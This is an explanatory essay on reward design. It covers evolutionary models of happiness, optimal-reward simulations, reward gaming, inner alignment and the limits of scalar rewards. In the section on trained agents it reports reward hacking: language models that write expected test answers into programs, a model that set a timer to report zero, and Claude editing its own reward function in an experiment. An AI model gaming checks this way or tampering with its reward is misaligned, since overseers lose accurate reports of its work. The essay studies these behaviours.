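Suppose a gatherer's best plan yields 10 pieces of fruit on average, with a standard deviation of 2 due to luck, and she cannot tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by ε = 0.05 or less. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, a plan that averages 5 pieces seems as good as the best one. If her happiness is instead 1 for at least 10 pieces and 0 for fewer, the best plan makes her happy half of the time and a plan that averages 9.75 pieces makes her happy 45% of the time, so she can reject any plan that averages less than 9.75.

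Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is optimal under their assumptions, and that the threshold approaches the best plan's average output as ε shrinks. If extreme happiness and misery strain the body, the step becomes a smoother S-shaped curve.

In a good season, the gatherer's best plan might yield 50 pieces. With the threshold still at 10, a plan that averages 13.3 would make her happy 95% of the time and seem as good as the best one. The threshold therefore has to rise to 50. She then habituates to the good season and is happy half of the time, as she was before it.

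The best threshold depends on any information that helps predict her harvest. Her own last harvest is useful if her luck or talent persists, and her neighbours' harvests are useful because everyone shares the same weather. In one version of the model, the threshold is her last harvest plus the change in her neighbours' average. If she gathered 10 pieces yesterday and her neighbours' average has risen from 14 to 16, she needs 12 pieces to be happy today.

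A person who foresaw this might hold back today to keep tomorrow's threshold low. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not foresee it, and cite psychological studies in which people underestimated how far they would adapt. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that evolution could reduce the problem by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience afterwards.

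### A simulated search for expectations and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for similar features by searching for optimal rewards. Their Q-learning agents received

w₁ r + w₂ [r − Q(s, a)] + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, and fitness is its total. The second term compares r with the agent's current estimate for that action, and the third compares r with an aspiration level ρ. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights along with a range of aspiration levels.

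In most of the grid worlds, food was worth 1, a few poisonous cells cost 1 and a few others were hard to leave. The table gives the average fitness with the best reward of each type:

| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7×7 grid, agent moves to a random cell after reaching food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
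| 7×7 grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13×13 grid, agent moves to a random cell after reaching food | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

The name "comparison" overstates what the third term does, because the designer sets ρ and there are no other agents to compare with. When ρ is constant, the term is the task reward minus a constant, much like the fitness-based rewards with a penalty for hunger in Boxes. Like that penalty, it makes the agent explore. Dubey and colleagues report that starting the agent with high estimates did not fully reproduce the benefit.

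The expectation term is more distinctive, and it helps most when food moves. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 and an aspiration level of 0.95 has stayed at the food for a long time. Its estimate of the value of staying approaches 100 with the task reward alone, 5 with comparison and 1.04 with both terms at full weight. If the food then disappears, the estimate based on the task reward alone takes about 690 steps to fall by half. The estimate with comparison reaches zero in about 51 steps, and the estimate with both terms does so in about seven.

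Using comparison alone caused problems in the large grid. Each visit to a cell without food lowered the agent's estimate for that cell, and reaching the food sent the agent back to such cells. In a simplified version, the agent began to avoid the food and took three steps where one would have been enough. The expectation term prevented this because it adds a positive amount to the reward when the agent expects a bad outcome and gets zero.

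Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent receives as its happiness, which they admit is simplistic. On that assumption, several of their agents were persistently dissatisfied. An agent whose aspiration level was too high received negative rewards throughout its life and had poor fitness. When ten slot-machine arms paid nearly the same, agents that compared payouts with an aspiration level earned about as much as agents that didn't. But the aspiration level was 3.5 and payouts averaged just under 1, so the agents that made the comparison fell about 2.5 short on every pull.

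In another test, the arms' average payouts drifted constantly. Total earnings were 32,220 with no aspiration level, 30,880 with a fixed one, and 34,609 with one that rose steadily. With the rising level, however, the agent's own reward declined over its life.

### Directness as the difference between motives

Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic motives differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. They add that, strictly speaking, even sex is intrinsically rewarding, because it makes lasting descendants more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

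Food, the standard extrinsic reward, has some features of an intrinsic one. Animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others, and texture and temperature affect how much they eat. Animals will also work for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they aren't deprived of anything. These observations count against a theory in which all reward comes from relieving a bodily need, but they don't show that directness distinguishes intrinsic motives from extrinsic ones.

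The claim also needs a measure of directness. Counting the steps to a meal gave an odd result in Boxes and Hungry-Thirsty. Directness also may not predict how strong a reward should be. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the right strength depends on what the animal misjudges, so an act with an obvious benefit may need no reward at all. Evidence that curiosity and hunger work by different learning mechanisms would be a stronger objection to the continuum claim, which holds that no firm feature distinguishes them.

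### Explaining motives after the fact

A researcher who can choose the fitness measure, the set of rewards and the agent's limitation can probably derive almost any motive. Samuelson and Swinkels expect evolution to influence an animal's choices more strongly where its information is poor, but in one of their own examples, the best reward for taking an option is zero where the information is worse and negative where it is better. In the simulations, the best aspiration level falls during life in one world, rises in another and stays fixed in a third, so a researcher could find a world to match almost any pattern of human ambition.

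Different models can also explain the same motive. Rayo and Becker derive habituation from limits on happiness, while Dubey and colleagues obtain a version of it without those limits, because it speeds up learning. *Hedonic Capital* describes evidence that people recover from misfortune and get used to good fortune. This evidence fits both models but only weakly supports either, since both were designed to explain habituation. And if a motive has no benefit today, a researcher can always suppose that it had one in the distant past.

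The objection is much weaker if researchers measure the limitation separately and then predict something they didn't already know. Rayo and Becker's model makes two predictions that surveys following the same people for years could contradict. First, a neighbour's current income lowers a person's happiness but the neighbour's past income raises it, so a neighbour who has always been richer lowers it less than one who has just become richer. Second, the weights on past income must be equal in size and opposite in sign for the person and the neighbours. Rayo and Becker discuss surveys suggesting that relative income matters more than absolute income, but they don't test these weights.

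Samuelson and Swinkels' account of temptation is also testable. It implies that hiding food makes dieters feel better even if they are certain to refuse it. A simple preference for immediate pleasure doesn't imply this, since hiding the food would not change what they eat. Their account of fear could be tested on dangers other than snakes and mushrooms, by checking whether people fear a danger more when it gives no survivable warning.

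The simulations suggest that animal species whose food moves often should abandon an empty site sooner, although a higher learning rate could have the same effect. Response rates alone would not show whether the reward or the learning rate is responsible. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, animal research has consistently found that more frequent reinforcement increases responding, whereas habituation theory predicts that repeating a stimulus reduces the response to it. An agent with the expectation term can show both effects, since its reward for familiar food shrinks while it keeps returning to the food.

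In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness from moment to moment followed their errors in predicting the probability, which they had to learn, but not their errors in predicting the reward itself. This supports a link between happiness and learning, but it counts against the formula that Dubey and colleagues use for happiness, in which a larger reward than expected always makes the agent happier.

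## When an agent's reward and its designer's objective come apart

In the optimal reward framework, designers deliberately give an agent a goal that differs from their own. Sorg and colleagues recommend this, arguing that agents usually have some limit and that the right goal depends on that limit. They acknowledge that it complicates design. It also creates a risk, because an optimal reward is optimal only for the agent and the range of environments used in the search. If either changes, the definition no longer guarantees that this reward does better than one that copies fitness.

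### When the environment changes

The human taste for sugar is a familiar example. It led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which they seldom had in excess, but it now leads people to overeat where sweets are cheap.

Samuelson and Swinkels' model of eating can show how a useful taste becomes harmful. In the earlier example, where an animal that refuses food succeeds with probability 1/3, a built-in pleasure in eating raises its overall success rate from 50% to 52.5%. Now suppose food becomes plentiful, so an animal that refuses it succeeds with probability 2/3. If nothing else changes, the same pleasure lowers the animal's overall success rate from 66.7% to 59.9%.

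A designer can repeat the reward search when the environment changes, or include more kinds of environment in the first search. Both remedies depend on the designer noticing or foreseeing the change.

### When the agent improves

A reward can also fail in an unchanged world if the agent becomes more capable. In the foraging world with hidden worms, the best reward gave 0.147 for a meal and up to 0.989 for an action the agent had not taken recently in the same state. That agent planned without accounting for how its own actions would change the novelty bonus.

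Suppose a better planner gets the same reward. It remembers where the worm could be and foresees every change in the bonus. The grid has nine cells and five actions (four moves and eating), which makes 45 combinations. Walking into a wall counts as an action, and so does trying to eat where there is no worm. Here are two things the planner could do:

- **Forage as fast as possible.** It eats every 8.7 steps, which earns 0.017 per step. But it uses only 22 combinations of state and action, so it leaves 22 steps between repeats on average. Its novelty bonus is therefore at most 0.989 × (1 − 1/22), or 0.944 per step, for a total of at most 0.961.
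- **Work through all 45 combinations in a fixed order, eating any worm it finds.** It never repeats a combination within 45 steps, so its bonus is at least 0.989 × (1 − 1/45), or 0.967 per step, even before it eats anything. It finds about two worms per circuit, or one every 25 steps.

The circuit earns more reward, although 20 of its 45 actions are steps into a wall. The planner might find a behavior that earns even more, but it would not choose to forage as fast as it can. The original agent planned less well but ate every 13 steps, so an agent that switched to this circuit would eat about half as much.

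*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. The foraging reward fails this test because switching from fast foraging to the circuit raises the agent's reward but lowers the number of worms it eats. A potential-based bonus would pass, but it could not have freed the original agent from its trap. A designer who improves the agent should therefore also search for a new reward.

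### What to achieve, not how

Sutton and Barto write in their textbook, as quoted by Singh and colleagues, that a designer should use the reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." A reward for novelty or for opening boxes seems to break this rule, since it encourages a particular way of getting food.

Singh and colleagues still think the rule is good advice for a designer who writes rewards by intuition. They cite work by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998), whose simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect a bonus for moving towards its goal. If the bonus equals the distance gained and riding away carries no penalty, a cyclist riding in a circle 10 metres across earns 10 per lap. After 100 laps, it overtakes a cyclist that earns 1,000 by riding directly to a goal 1,000 metres away. Such failures are common, and DeepMind (2020) collected around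 60 examples of agents that exploited a loophole in their task.

Singh and colleagues reply that their rewards came from an extensive search that tested each reward by its effect on fitness. A search that scored cyclists by whether they reached the goal would have rejected the bonus for moving towards it. This is a good reply for the agents and environments in the search. But if the cyclists in the search had been too clumsy to turn in small circles, the search might have selected the bonus, and the designer would have discovered the problem only with a better cyclist.

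### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent could allow for such mistakes by treating its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes, instead of taking it literally. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. If the robot later comes to lava, its reward may give the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

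Here the designer is limited, rather than the agent, and chooses a reward that works reasonably well in the environments she has in mind. Let w be the true weights on the features of a path, such as the number of grass cells, and w̃ the weights that Alice writes. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's path when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The robot's beliefs about the true weights are then

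P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot assigns to w before it sees Alice's reward, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum, or integral, of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. The formula gives more probability to true objectives for which Alice's reward produces better behaviour in training than the alternatives would.

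Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it across one patch of grass. The true value of crossing grass is either −1 or +1, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. With β = 1, Alice would write the dirt reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, if she dislikes grass, and with probability 0.27 if she likes it. A robot that receives the dirt reward is therefore 73% confident that grass is bad, or 95% confident if β = 3.

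No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero whichever reward Alice writes, and it has no effect on the exponential or on Z. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava, even if Alice's reward happens to give lava a positive weight.

The robot then has to act on these beliefs. If it maximised its average reward over all the possible weights, it would behave as though the average weights were certain. It therefore draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the path with the best worst case:

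ξ\* = arg max_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

If the sample includes weights of −10 and +1 for lava, crossing one lava cell gives the robot a reward of −10 in the worst case, so it takes a longer route around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at each step of the path, which was substantially more reliable. For each terrain, this method needs only one sampled set of weights that gives that terrain a low value, while the formula above needs a single set that gives every terrain a low value at once.

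Their main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava on randomly generated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot could either identify each terrain directly or had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers for each cell and had no lava detector.

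The cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that took its reward literally, even in a harder version where the reward was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Both robots did much worse when the reward instead depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious robot's inference considered only paths planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out both a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

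This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show why treating reward as evidence is not enough. They imagine a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Even if the robot suspects this reward, it has no more reason to trust the reward it gets for baking cakes. They prove that if any reward could be false in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible worst-case loss. Even when only a limited number of states have false rewards, an agent that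 treats its reward as evidence can do almost as badly as possible.

Inverse Reward Design avoids this result by also assuming that the robot knows which environments the designer had in mind and that the reward produces good behaviour in them. Everitt and colleagues recommend giving the robot another source of information, such as a person who evaluates the shower from outside it, so that the robot doesn't have to rely on the reward it receives in the shower.

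In principle, the same inference could help when an agent improves, because it includes a model of how the agent will respond to each reward. The better planner in the foraging world could reason about why a designer would give its more limited predecessor a novelty bonus. But the predecessor both ate worms and visited many cells, so it might still be unclear which of these the designer wanted. The lava experiments do not test this case, since they model the robot as nearly optimal.

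### What a trained agent comes to pursue

So far, the agent has been trying to maximise the reward it receives. This is true of the planners in the foraging world, which consult the reward at every decision. An agent that has learned its behaviour through training may pursue something else, so there are three things to distinguish:

| Agent | Fitness | Reward | What the agent may come to pursue |
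|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Descendants | Pleasure from sweet food | A particular fruit tree |
| Maze agent | Finding the door | 1 for reaching a door | Red objects |
| Model that writes code | A working program | Passing the tests | Passing the tests by any means |

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red objects earn the same reward. If the doors are blue in a later maze, the second agent may go skilfully to the nearest red object. The reward already described what the designer wanted, so better reward design would not have corrected this mistake without also changing the training mazes.

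Hubinger and colleagues study trained systems that search internally for actions that score well on some objective, which they call the mesa-objective. The base objective is the measure used to train the system. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Not every trained system has a mesa-objective. A neural network could be like a bottle cap, which is designed to keep water in but doesn't search for ways to do so.

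Evolution illustrates the distinction, since it selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. The optimal reward framework adds a step, in which evolution selects a reward system and the animal then learns from its rewards what to pursue. In this framework, a difference between reward and fitness can help a limited agent, so a designer who always tried to remove it could make the agent perform worse.

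Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about the last step, from the reward to what the agent pursues. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that policy-gradient training is unlikely to make reward an agent's main goal. In these methods, reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but the update rule doesn't require the agent to think about reward.

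For example, suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer cares about rubbish. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the policy with the most reward don't show otherwise, because they require more exploration than an agent in the real world can safely do.

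Paul Christiano replied that limited exploration would plausibly make an agent care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden argued that small mismatches are to be expected when people rate an agent's answers, because the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out what they will rate most highly. Steve Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler policies, could outweigh a small advantage in reward. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that an agent able to predict the effects of its own training would also predict its future rewards and pursue them.

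These replies make Turner's conclusion less certain for capable agents, particularly ones that plan. But his practical advice fits the optimal reward framework quite well. He thinks designers should judge a reward by what it trains an agent to do, and stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise. Singh and colleagues also judge a reward by its results, but they measure fitness and do not examine which goals the agent has learned.

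In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner reports that leading language models often meet a specification in unintended ways, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A commenter describes a model that was asked to speed up a function and instead changed the timer to report zero. Turner distinguishes such shortcuts from seeking reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even after researchers had gradually encouraged it to do so. Still, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand reward before reinforcement learning begins. Another commenter thinks models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense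 closer to the reward than to what people intended, and so may be partly reward-seeking. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone who is right, since a model could take the same shortcut for either reason.

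## Which goals a scalar reward can express

A designer can replace a bad reward with a better one only if a better one exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one always does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes Sutton's claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of the reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step.

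The hypothesis concerns only whether some reward ranks behaviour in the same order as the goal does, not whether an agent can learn from that reward. A reward of 1 at the exit of a maze may rank behaviour correctly and still be useless to an agent that never finds the exit. The hypothesis does not consider the agent's limits, which are central to the optimal reward problem. It also does not cover whether maximising reward would produce intelligence.

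### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. They consider three things Alice might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all other policies unacceptable
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
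- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

An ordering conveys more than a single best policy. For example, if Alice tells Bob only to reach a goal quickly, she hasn't told him whether walking into a fire is worse than never leaving the start.

The reward must be Markov, so it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It expresses a task if the returns from the starting state agree with Alice's ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three meanings of "task" includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Some of these are artificial, such as a preference about what Bob would do in a state he can never reach, but others are natural. Suppose Alice wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, and doesn't mind which. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward can make the four acceptable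 policies better than all the rest.

### The "exclusive or" case

In the simplest example, which has two states and two actions, a conveyor belt carries a rat back and forth between cells A and B, whatever the rat does. Each cell has a left lever and a right lever. Alice wants the rat to press left in one cell and right in the other, but doesn't mind which cell gets which. LR denotes the policy "left in A, right in B", and the other policies are named the same way.

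Let d_A and d_B be the discounted number of visits to each cell. These are the same for every policy because the rat cannot affect the belt. The four policies are worth

V(LR) = d_A r(A, L) + d_B r(B, R)

V(RL) = d_A r(A, R) + d_B r(B, L)

V(LL) = d_A r(A, L) + d_B r(B, L)

V(RR) = d_A r(A, R) + d_B r(B, R)

The two acceptable policies and the two unacceptable ones contain the same four terms, so

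V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, so no reward can express the task.

For example, suppose the rat starts in A, γ is 0.9, and Alice gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in A and 1 for pressing right in B. LR is then worth 10, but RL is worth 0, less than either LL (5.26) or RR (4.74).

Abel and colleagues note that the task remains inexpressible even if Alice can choose how actions move the rat. This is because an agent can improve any suboptimal policy by changing its action in a single state. Changing one action in LR or RL gives LL or RR, so if either acceptable policy is suboptimal, an unacceptable one does at least as well. If both are optimal, at least one unacceptable policy ties with them.

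However, Alice could choose LR and reward only that. The rat would then behave acceptably, although the reward would rank RL last. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. Sorg's reward of −1 for every departure from a chosen policy is an example. Skalse and Abate still ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward should therefore at least rank less harmful failures above more harmful ones.

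### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so every comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses linear programming to look for rewards that make all acceptable policies equally good and better than the others by a margin ε. If no positive ε is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task.

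The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies, but only 20 differ from a given policy in exactly one state. Checking the neighbours is enough because any suboptimal policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, and this series must pass through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set. In the lever example, the neighbours are LL and RR, and the equation above rules out a positive ε.

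Requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good can make a goal impossible to express with a reward. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except RR. If LR, RL and LL have the same value, the equation gives RR that value too. If she allows the acceptable policies to differ in value, she can give a reward of 1 for every left press. LL then has a value of 10, LR 5.26, RL 4.74 and RR 0.

In small random environments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So failures occur beyond a few contrived cases. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer would encounter the problem.

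### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences about outcomes rather than policies. Alice compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. Two policies that lead to the same lottery are equally good, so her goal can no longer include a preference about an unreachable state. They identify five axioms that her preferences must satisfy, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

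| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, Alice prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view at all, for instance between justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to one for an apple or chocolate |
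| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Putting one aim so far above another that no chance of losing it is acceptable |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 | Preferences about later events that depend on earlier ones |

The first four axioms hold exactly when Alice's preferences correspond to a utility u for each history, with lotteries ranked by their average utility. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom is

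u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means that step t comes first and A follows. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. For any history h, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is a Markov reward with a discount that, unlike the usual γ, can vary from step to step. It may be 0 at the end of a game, for example, so that nothing afterwards counts. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They neither confirm nor reject the reward hypothesis, because its truth depends on whether every goal satisfies the axioms.

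The lever task violates the fifth axiom. Alice wants the rat to press right in B if it pressed left in A, and left in B if it pressed right in A. Under the axiom, adding an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two histories, but it can never reverse the preference between them.

A more ordinary goal breaks the same axiom. Suppose a robot tries to maximise the sum of two people's discounted benefits. The impatient person has a discount factor of 0.5, and the patient one has 0.9. The robot can do something worth 1 to the impatient person or 0.8 to the patient one. If it acts now, it should help the impatient person. If three identical steps come first, the two benefits are worth 0.125 and 0.58, so it should help the patient one. Skalse and Abate cite work by Silviu Pitis and colleagues showing that the best policy for such goals may change over time.

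Independence can fail too. Suppose a taxi company wants each taxi to earn as much as possible while using no more than 50 kWh of electricity a day on average. Plan X earns £100 a day and uses 50 kWh, while plan Y earns £200 and uses 100 kWh. The company prefers X because Y breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss then decides each morning whether the taxi follows its plan or stays in the garage. X averages £50 and 25 kWh, and Y averages £100 and 50 kWh. Both meet the limit, so the company now prefers Y. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and show that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

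Many real budgets are limits on an average, so calling the taxi company irrational would be odd. Still, the company could change its goal to a limit on the electricity the fleet actually uses in a day, and give a very low utility to any day over that limit. This goal satisfies independence, but its reward has to depend on the fleet's running total of electricity used.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

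The company might also put a price on electricity, so that a taxi's reward is its fares minus £λ per kWh. If λ is below 2, the taxi follows plan Y every day and exceeds the limit. If λ is above 2, it stays in the garage. At exactly 2, every option has a reward of zero, so the taxi has no reason to choose a mixture that meets the limit.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a goal defined over several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express any goal that weighted sums fail to capture. Apart from special cases, this excludes constrained goals, goals that put one objective strictly first, and goals that count how many objectives reach a target.

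A scalar reward also cannot express the goal of making the worst-served objective as good as possible. Suppose one policy collects 10 units of food and no water, another collects 10 units of water and no food, and a third alternates between them at random and averages 5 of each. The third policy is best by this standard. But under any weighted sum of food and water, its value is halfway between the other two, so it cannot beat both.

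In this result, a reward matches a goal only if it ranks every policy correctly, including random ones. But if a designer cares only about a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety will put safety first throughout the list.

A goal can also involve risk. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by averaging a function of the return that flattens out, such as its square root. The certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Raising the return from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. A Markov reward must be the same for the same step, whatever reward the agent has already received. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories identically, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5, then one return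 is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but isn't a rescaling and shift, so no Markov reward can turn a return into its square root.

Part of this limit comes from the fixed discount factor. Let G be an undiscounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and let the goal be to maximise the average of 1 − e^{−αG}, a standard model of risk aversion. If u(h) is this score for history h, then

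u(t·h) = [1 − e^{−αr(t)}] + e^{−αr(t)} u(h)

This fits Bowling and colleagues' form, with a discount of e^{−αr(t)}. The more the agent earns on a step, the less its later earnings count. The square root doesn't fit the form, so a variable discount makes only some risk-averse goals expressible.

Skalse and Abate's third class is what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start". In any single environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. But those states can differ between environments. If a door in the corridor opens both ways in one environment and only one way in another, the agent can return from the cell behind it only in the first. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can express a truly modal task in every environment.

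In a related result, Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. This matters for the optimal reward problem because one reward has to serve a range of environments. An agent that learns a model could estimate for itself which states allow a return, but its reward would then depend on that model as well as on the current step.

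### Other ways to state a goal

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer could state the goal in another form. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 forms by asking which orderings of policies each can express. The policies may be random but have no memory. Five of the forms show the main differences:

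| Form of goal | How it scores a policy | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | Goals where a tiny change in the policy makes a sudden difference |
| Reward machine | The same, but a small memory of past events switches between reward functions | The same sudden differences |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement such as "never touch the fire" is true of the whole trajectory | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic world |
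| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless life | Differences that appear only early in life |
| Function of the expected return | For example, 1 if the expected return reaches a target and 0 otherwise | Some goals that a reward machine can express |

Suppose an agent has a probability ε of falling into a hole on each step. If it lives forever, it is certain to fall eventually unless ε is 0. Under the goal "never fall", ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.5 are therefore equally bad, and ε = 0 is perfect. With a reward of 1 on each step until it falls and γ = 0.9, the agent's return is 10 when ε is 0 and 9.91 when ε is 0.001. A discounted return always changes gradually as ε changes, so it cannot match the goal's sudden jump at ε = 0.

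Alice could even solve the lever task by ranking policies by a function of their expected return. She could set the rewards so that LL has a return of 2, RR −2, and LR and RL 0, and then prefer policies whose expected return is closest to 0. But standard algorithms maximise expected return, so they would choose LL.

Some forms can express far more than any in the table, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise them. Some of the team's results also depend on impractical assumptions. One form may need as many reward functions as there are combinations of state, action and next state, which is 405 in a world with nine cells and five actions. Another relies on encoding a whole trajectory in the digits of one number. The researchers leave open how much expressive power a designer can gain before the goal becomes too hard to learn.

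They also question whether a designer needs the extra power. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, any preference among lotteries over them that can't be represented by an average of trajectory scores must violate the independence or continuity axiom. Anyone who accepts these axioms as part of rationality has little reason to want such a goal.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

Many of the inexpressible goals become expressible if the reward can depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough for this. If u is the utility of a history, the reward for adding step t to history h can be

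r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These differences add up to the utility of the whole history. The fitness function in the optimal reward problem has the same freedom.

The lever task needs very little memory. If the rat's state in B includes which lever it last pressed in A, Alice can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. With γ = 0.9, LR and RL are then worth 4.74, and LL and RR are worth 0. An agent that keeps a running total of its earnings can receive the increase in the square root of that total as its reward. The robot with two owners needs only a clock.

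Even a reward based on the full history cannot express the company's original limit on average electricity use. Such a reward still ranks lotteries by an average, so it cannot reproduce a preference that reverses when both options are mixed with a day in the garage. For goals like this, the designer needs a different kind of objective. Skalse and Abate note that specialised learning algorithms already exist for several such goals, including constrained goals and goals that put one objective first.

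Rewards that depend on the past make learning slower. In a world with five actions, there are almost 10 million possible sequences of ten actions. If the reward could depend on every detail of the sequence, the agent would hardly ever meet the same situation twice, and it could apply little of what it learned in one situation to the next. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, since doing so may require remembering its whole history.

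Leaving the memory out of the agent's state doesn't avoid the drawback, because the rat then can't tell why pressing left in B is rewarded only some of the time.

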